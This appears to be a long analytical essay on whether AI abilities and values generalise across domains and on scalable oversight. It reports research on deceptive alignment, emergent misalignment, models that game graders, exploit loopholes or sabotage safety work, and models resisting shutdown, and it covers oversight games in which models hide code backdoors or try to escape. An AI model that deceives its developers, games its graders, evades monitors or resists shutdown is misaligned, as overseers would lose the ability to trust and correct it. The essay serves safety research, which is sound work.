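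Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal. He imagines a company that trains an AI system in games and simulations to follow instructions, avoid side effects and accept shutdown. Everything goes well until the system becomes much more capable, and then the training no longer makes it accept shutdown.

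Soares expects this because a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and nothing comparable leads it to adopt the goals its developers want. He doesn't assume that the system improves its own design, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to improve theirs.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects bad goals. This could be true one skill at a time. A model's knowledge of biology might extend to cases its training never covered while its habit of refusing dangerous requests does not, and that would be a problem even if the model had learned nothing new about physics. The second is that the change will be sudden and will affect every field at once. This requires all these abilities to share a common core, which is close to assuming one underlying ability.

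The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes that assumption explicit. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program. A machine can't have this property in part. He argues that humans have the equivalent property because we can form new abstractions for anything we come across, from chemistry to geopolitics. On his view, a system that can do original work in mathematics can also learn to scheme, because both use the same machinery. Safety methods developed on systems without that machinery would then fail on systems with it.

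The analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Even some extremely simple systems are Turing complete. If generality is similar, AI may have passed the threshold long ago without any jump in ability. Ruthenis also argues that if general intelligence didn't exist, we would see animals succeed in ways we couldn't understand. LeCun would presumably answer that people don't notice what they can't understand.

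### Hanson's many pieces

This disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could quickly go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful through a few deep insights and the system's self-improvement. Hanson thought ability consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, which people acquire one by one. He expected projects to copy and trade these pieces, so that none would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought progress could still be fast, but that the whole economy would speed up together.

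| | Yudkowsky, Soares and Ruthenis | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | A jump in many fields at once | Separate gains in each field |
| Training for particular skills | Unnecessary once the core is in place | Necessary for as long as skills are missing |
| Competition | One project may leave the rest behind | Several projects stay close together |
| Safety training | Works, then fails across the board | Fails in particular places, which people can find and fix |

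So far, most of the evidence in the table favours Hanson. AI systems are still uneven, developers still pay for training data in particular fields, and several companies have models of similar ability. But Hanson's picture doesn't fit the fact that one way of training language models produced skills in many fields without separate training for each, or that better models tend to be better at most things.

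AI has recently settled famous open problems in mathematics while remaining under human control, which challenges Ruthenis's earlier claim that only a system that was already a threat to humanity could make very significant discoveries. He could reply that the proofs recombine known ideas, or that the systems have general intelligence but haven't yet fully developed it. He allowed for both possibilities in advance, which makes his view hard to test.

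Even a sudden jump wouldn't prove him right. Suppose that each idea a system has leads to $r$ further ideas on average. One idea then leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

ideas, counting the first. That is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Steady improvement in $r$ would look like an explosion, although no new kind of ability had appeared.

Soares said that he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which ones. He also acknowledged that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. The evidence since then makes his prediction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

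### Are smarter agents more coherent?

In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned another common assumption, that a superintelligent system will pursue one goal consistently. People are intelligent, yet they often work against themselves. Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence. Within each category, the second group generally judged entities less coherent if the first group had judged them more intelligent. He called this the "hot mess" theory.

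The pilot study was small, and its raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an intelligent creature's plans may look incoherent only because they are hard to follow. He also noted that a less coherent agent can be more effective. An agent with 100 units of ability that applies a fifth of them to its goal puts in four times as much as an agent with 10 units that applies half. A reply under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that the concern should be how much a system influences its environment.

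Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If a second model answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average squared error is also 9, but all of it is from variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

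Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* still argues that the experiments don't settle the matter.

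The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

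The forum writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models grew, or their consistency didn't change. He also points out that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, doesn't measure the amount of error. For example, one model might have a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a better one might have 0.01 and 0.09. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 90%, but the better model has a hundredth of the error and a lower variance. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism, said the study covered only one aspect of coherence, and promised revisions.

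The experiments were also unlikely to find a model with a hidden goal, because most used questions with known answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers train models towards the wrong objective. And developers have a strong reason to train for consistency over time, because they want agents that can work on one project for days. The study is evidence that larger models don't automatically become consistent, but it is weaker evidence that future systems will be inconsistent.

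### Agent foundations without a threshold

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given the speed of AI progress. They hadn't concluded that general intelligence was an incoherent idea. The research continues elsewhere, and *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a conference of about 35 people in March 2026.

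The work on consistent choice and corrigibility is still useful without a sharp threshold for general intelligence, because it applies to any agent with preferences and an off switch. The demand for a complete theory before the first general system appears becomes less urgent. That demand makes sense if safety methods will all fail at once and researchers will have no chance to try again. If abilities develop separately, researchers can test a partial theory on today's agents, find where it fails and improve it.

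Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* that he can't usefully experiment on existing AI models because they don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. A commenter on his essay asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents that explains nothing about current AI or human beings. Altair's position is reasonable if powerful agents will differ in kind from everything that exists now. If they won't, a theory of corrigibility should already be able to predict which current models will resist being switched off, and on which tasks.

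## Do values learned in one domain carry over to others?

A theory of corrigibility describes how an agent ought to respond to correction. Developers of language models mostly take the more direct approach of training a model on examples of good behaviour and hoping it will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Constitutional AI uses an AI system that follows a written list of principles to do much of this judging. Character training has a similar purpose. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as building traits, values and manner into the model itself, because a personality that comes only from a prompt isn't stable.

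A constitution is attractive because a short text might cover many situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes two earlier findings that support this. Training on one general principle, "do what's best for humanity", can partly work even for faults that nobody has listed. Documents explaining why a behaviour is good improved a Claude model's conduct in new situations more than demonstrations alone.

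All these methods depend on whether a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do, generalise. This is a different question from whether its abilities do. A model that can write a convincing phishing email may refuse to, and may keep refusing as it gets better at writing them. A model that can't write one may seem just as well behaved, but we learn nothing about its disposition until it acquires the skill.

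Oldenburg and colleagues claimed that Constitutional AI assumes a single value system that training can shape. But the method could also work on a model with a thousand separate habits if the training reached each of them. A single value system would help in cases that nobody thought to include in the training.

### Running right instead of finding the coin

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead. If someone moves the coin, the agent still runs and jumps skilfully, so its ability has carried over to the new level but the intended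 goal hasn't.

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying possibility, in which a model has some other aim but behaves well in training because it expects its developers to change it if it behaves badly. More training examples could fix the coin problem, since an agent that runs right will sometimes miss the coin and lose reward. But they might not fix deceptive alignment, because the deceptive model earns full reward on the new examples too.

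Neither problem requires general intelligence. The coin agent could only play its game. Deceptive alignment requires two specific skills, planning and recognising when someone is checking, as well as an aim that persists across contexts. A model whose bad aim appears only in programming tasks has no reason to protect that aim by behaving well in a medical conversation. Deceptive alignment therefore depends more on broad values than on broad ability.

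### Emergent misalignment

In January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. A copy trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way.

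How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then looked for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed. Each trained model then completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

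Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly worse than their secure-code counterparts in both runs. Three others did so in one run. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

The misbehaviour also came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, and its answers to unrelated prompts were not yet measurably worse. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training before the misbehaviour appeared kept an average of 93% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

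This advice is useful for a company that tests a model while adapting it, but it is less reassuring about training in general. "Not measurably worse" depends on how sensitive the test is, and a developer who doesn't test for broad misbehaviour won't know when to stop. In other settings, models may also start misbehaving broadly sooner after they learn the skill. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a study in which models read about ways to cheat on training tasks and then had the chance to use them. The models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the same time as they learned to cheat.

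Even when bad behaviour spreads, it doesn't spread evenly. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad advice as well as insecure code, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

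Here $r$ is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40.

Averaged over the datasets, Gemma-4-31B had a $\Delta$ of 0.425 for deception and less than 0.07 for each of the other seven behaviours. Ministral-3-14B got much worse on nearly every behaviour, but it also lost some general competence, which may account for part of the change. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method reached only some parts of its unusual design.

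The usual single score for misalignment hides these differences. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The score correlates well with the average amount of change (0.84), but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model has become dishonest or bigoted.

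Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. The choice of questions also matters. On average across their models, training on insecure code led to a score of zero on the original eight questions but still increased discrimination ($\Delta$ = 0.18). A smaller model may therefore pass a test only because the test lacks the questions that would reveal a problem.

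Nobody has settled why the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and bad examples make it more likely to imitate a villainous one. Another is that the model picks up the intention the examples imply. Researchers have some evidence for the first explanation from studying the models' internals, but most of these explanations are based on different models and datasets, so they are hard to compare.

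### Good behaviour can spread too

Researchers have now trained models to have one disposition and checked what else changes. The same kind of experiment would be the most informative one for abilities. In emergent misalignment experiments, the trained disposition is a bad behaviour.

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour carries over from one domain to others. They trained two models identically for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with ordinary training, while the other was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction in conversations about health. They then tested both models on subjects other than health.

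The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It got significantly worse on one evaluation.

More frequent refusals do not fully explain the model's improvement. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, the refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The improvement came from the rewards, not from the subject matter alone. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly.

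The experiment is good evidence that honesty about medicine can carry over to honesty about code. It is weaker evidence that honesty leads to other virtues, because the training data covered fifteen traits and the training may have rewarded those virtues too.

The result may also depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

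### One kind of goodness or three?

If good behaviour spreads so easily, we might expect models that do well on one safety test to do well on all of them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found roughly this pattern in 24 models from nine developers. It tested them on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, often with a user who kept pushing over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.84. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance in scores, and the second explained 7.8%.

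*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a different structure, based on 134 models and eight existing benchmarks. A single factor fitted the data badly and explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with strictness.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the leading dimension |
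|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24, from nine developers | 37 behaviours | 60% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134, from many developers | 8 benchmarks | 47% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 | A large set of alignment evaluations | 28% |

The studies can all be right because they measured different things. Suppose one model refuses every request, another answers every request, and a third can usually tell which requests are harmful.

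| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% |
| Tells them apart | 90% | 90% |

The two columns correlate negatively if models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and positively if they differ mainly in how well they judge requests. The eight benchmarks include separate tests for each column, and models that did well on two of the refusal tests tended to do badly on the test of answering harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Petrova and Burden give their top mark to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so models get credit for good judgement and little for strictness alone.

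The word "honesty" also covers different behaviors. One of the eight benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats false statements, while Petrova and Burden test whether a model flatters, manipulates or deceives someone under pressure. A model could know many facts and still lie about its own mistakes.

Part of Petrova and Burden's general factor probably reflects ability, since a model needs some skill to work out what a complicated situation calls for. The factor correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index among the 19 models that have both scores, so the two share about half their variance. Another part may come from differences between companies, as in the "contingent" explanation of correlated abilities, because a developer that spends heavily on safety will probably work on many behaviours at once. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. Such differences would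 help explain why Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker leading dimension among OpenAI's own models, although they also used different tests.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the general factor, and the loading was small (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high score is supposed to mean good behaviour on every scenario, so a negative loading would mean they are more inclined to do so. With only 24 models, a loading this close to zero is also compatible with no relationship. Someone who wants to know whether a model will accept being switched off should therefore test that directly, even if the model is honest and polite.

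### Models that please the grader

A model could also do well on many alignment tests by working out what the tests reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. It may want approval for its own sake or, like a deceptively aligned model, to protect some other aim. A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

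Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They used training rather than a prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

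| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to its estimate of the grader's preferences. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences in harmless matters of style during training. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as responsive to the grader as the original.

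All the o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so we can't infer from these rates how the released model behaved. The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

Højmark and colleagues also warn against treating reward-seeking as something a model either has or lacks. A model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training and rely on other habits in ordinary conversation. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Jan Betley suggests describing a model by the computations that influence its actions, each of which can be activated by particular contexts. On this view, calling a model honest is shorthand for many such computations,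 and a new situation may activate only some of them. This view of values resembles pluralism about intelligence.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

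A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a local trick works in only one training environment, while working out what the grader wants succeeds in all of them. Each round of training in an environment multiplies the weight of its local trick by four. It only doubles the weight of the grader strategy, but that strategy keeps its gains from one environment to the next. The grader strategy starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about a millionth of the trick's. If developers divide 60 rounds equally among $n$ environments, the final weights are

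$$\text{local trick: } 4^{60/n} = 2^{120/n} \qquad\qquad \text{grader strategy: } 2^{60} \times 2^{-20} = 2^{40}$$

The local trick beats the grader strategy by $2^{60}$ to $2^{40}$ with two environments, ties with it at three, and loses by $2^{12}$ to $2^{40}$ with ten. In an earlier mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

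The example assumes that gains carry over between environments, which the experiments on dispositions try to test. Its reasoning also favours any other strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over doing what the user wants only when graders make mistakes, and models do seem to find those mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four environments with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model evaluate itself, often learned to exploit them without being told to.

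Even a company that rejects the idea of general intelligence has commercial reasons to train one model on many kinds of tasks. If the prediction is right, that variety could give the model a more general tendency to please graders, whether or not its abilities have a common source.

### Four combinations of ability and values

A model's abilities and values can each be broad or uneven across domains. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, its values are usefully broad if behaving well in the tested domains means it will also behave well in the rest.

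Suppose a developer tests a model's behaviour in five of 20 domains. A model with broad ability is competent in all 20, while one with uneven ability is competent in the five tested domains and three others. If values are broad, there is a 10% chance that the model behaves badly everywhere. If they are uneven, there is a separate 10% chance of bad behaviour in each domain. Assume that the tests always detect bad behaviour. The table gives the chance that a model that passes all five tests still behaves badly in at least one domain where it is competent.

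| | Broad values | Uneven values |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability | 0% | $1 - 0.9^{15} = 79\%$ |
| Uneven ability | 0% | $1 - 0.9^{3} = 27\%$ |

Broad ability with uneven values is the most dangerous combination, because the model is competent in many domains where nobody has checked its behaviour. Soares expects a sharp left turn to produce this combination, but it can also arise gradually and without a common core of intelligence.

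Broad values are safer here only because developers can use tests to tell good ones from bad ones. A model with consistently bad values would be terrible to release, but the developer would find out at the first test. Deceptive alignment removes this protection. A deceptively aligned model has the same aim everywhere but behaves well only where it expects to be tested, so from the developer's perspective it belongs in the top right of the table. It is the worst case there because its failures would all serve that aim, whereas people could fix scattered faults one at a time.

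Current models seem to lie between the two columns. Good and bad behaviour both carry over between domains, but only partly, and more for some traits than others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like trying to score well in training and evaluation. This trend would make a model's faults less scattered and harder to find with tests that it recognises as tests.

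Uneven ability offers some temporary protection. When a model with uneven values becomes competent in the remaining 12 domains, its chance of behaving badly somewhere rises from 27% to 79%, even if its values don't change. A developer that adds a skill to a model therefore needs to retest the model's behaviour in the domains where the skill is useful, including those where the model had seemed harmless.

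## Can people and weaker models check systems that are stronger only in places?

Testing how a model behaves in a new domain requires someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, which is hard when the model is better at the work than the people checking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of an AI system that writes a contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but if a second AI system pointed out a flaw, they could quickly judge the few lines involved.

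Scalable oversight is the search for methods like this. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers often shorten this to "weaker" overseers and "stronger" systems, as if people and AI systems could all be ranked on a single scale. Oldenburg and colleagues say the agenda makes a stronger assumption, that there is a universal process of intelligence. But its main methods differ in how much they depend on even a single scale.

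### Debate, decomposition and weak labels

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. A person or weaker model judges which side won, and training rewards that side. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not solve the whole problem.

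Shah and colleagues explain that debate works only if lying without getting caught is harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater might break a claim into many smaller claims, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the error is.

Debate requires a debater skilled at finding flaws and a judge skilled at recognising them once someone points them out. Researchers rely on a single scale when they choose a "stronger" debater and a "weaker" judge by overall ability and assume that each will have the specific skill its role requires.

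Another method is to break a task into parts that people can check. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets a model's help with those, and combines the answers. The model learns from the combined answer and can then help with harder questions. Recursive reward modelling trains helper models on simpler problems and uses them to supervise work on harder ones. Both methods rely on ordering tasks from easy to hard, but the order may be different for people and models. A model might prove a theorem but misread the accompanying diagram, failing on a part that looks trivial to a person.

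In weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model trains on those labels, even though some will be wrong. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the labels were meant to teach without copying the mistakes. Suppose the weaker model labels 80% of proofs correctly. If its errors are random, the stronger model may learn what makes a proof valid and score well above 80%. But if the weaker model accepts every long proof, the stronger model may learn that long proofs are valid.

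In these experiments, the weaker model stands in for people supervising superhuman AI. But a small model may be worse than a large one at nearly everything, while people will probably remain better than AI at some things. This matters because, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the gains from weak-to-strong training depend heavily on the two models knowing different things, and a single measure of strength doesn't show how their knowledge differs.

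Some newer versions of the method try to identify which model's answers to rely on. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows an answer, so that developers can use the weak labels selectively. The classifier generalized to some extent from one set of questions to others, including mathematics and reading comprehension. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to identify the more reliable supervision from several weak models when new data differ from the old.

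### Google DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress on a task won't stop when AI matches the most capable human at it. They cite tasks where AI is already ahead, such as protein structure prediction and chess. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the usual rating formula, the program would be expected to win 98.8% of the time. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems are becoming more general, and that they know of no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level.

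None of this requires one underlying ability, because the assumption applies to each task separately. The plan focuses on systems that each match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

From this assumption, Shah and colleagues infer that supervision gets harder "as the capability gap widens", which again treats capability as a single scale. An uneven system has a different gap for every task, and on some tasks the overseer is more capable. Shah and colleagues do recognise that people and AI can have complementary strengths. They also say that a core difficulty for research is imitating the future gap. Experimenters can hide information from the judge, but this doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. They can use a weaker model as the judge, but it may be unable to follow the debate at all.

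### Predicting oversight from general strength

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, make the single scale explicit. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model has a chess-style rating in each role, and the Guard's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

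where $E_G$ is the Guard's rating and $E_H$ is the Houdini's. They then relate a model's rating at the game, $E$, to its general strength, $g$:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model can't play the game at all. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general strength adds $\alpha$ points of strength at the game. Above $g_2$, more general strength makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. For $g$, the paper uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers, and acknowledges that they are an imperfect measure.

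They tested the idea on four games. The last column estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general strength | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
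| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who guessed at random would win half the time.

The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage at the game over a Houdini of equal general strength, and $\alpha$ is 1 for both. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general, the advantage disappears and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the chance falls to 56%, because all three checks have to succeed.

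The formula lets general strength matter more in some games than others. But under it, two models with the same general strength always perform equally well in the same role in a game, and a stronger model never performs worse in that role. Nested oversight also needs each intermediate model to be a good enough overseer in every domain that matters, and a model with uneven abilities might not be.

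A single rating can hide which skill has improved, as one of Engels and colleagues' own results shows. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better as Houdinis because they were better at programming, and so more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models.

### When the average is 50%

Suppose an overseer is rated 1500 in both software and biology. One system is rated 1900 in software and 1100 in biology, and another is rated 1500 in both. Both systems average 1500.

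| Situation | Overseer succeeds against the uneven system | Against the even system |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 9% | 50% |
| Biology | 91% | 50% |
| Domain chosen at random | 50% | 50% |
| Domain chosen by the system | 9% | 50% |
| System must avoid detection in both domains | 92% | 75% |

On average, the overseer succeeds half the time against either system. But if the uneven system can choose where to misbehave, it goes undetected 91% of the time. If a plan requires going undetected in both domains, and the two checks are independent, the overseer does better against the uneven system. This resembles the earlier example of taking power, where a missing skill protected people only if the system couldn't work around it.

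People usually give AI the work it does better than they do, so ordinary use concentrates it in the domains where they are worst at checking it, even if the system can't identify those domains.

A second overseer with different strengths helps a lot. Suppose it has a rating of 1900 in software and 1100 in biology, so its average is also 1500. If the two overseers' errors are independent, at least one of them catches the uneven system 55% of the time in software and 95% of the time in biology. This raises the worst-case catch rate from 9% to 55%. If the second overseer made the same mistakes as the first, the rate would stay at 9%.

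Having different models check each other helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable. It also reports that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

### Which gap matters in a debate?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether overall strength predicts when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct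 and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

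Of the two Qwen pairs, the one that benefited from debate had a gap in solving ability of 8.5 points, and the one that didn't had a gap of 13.2 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether the proposed solution was correct, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these conditions from general capability.

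Training with debate also works in at least one setting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The larger model started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

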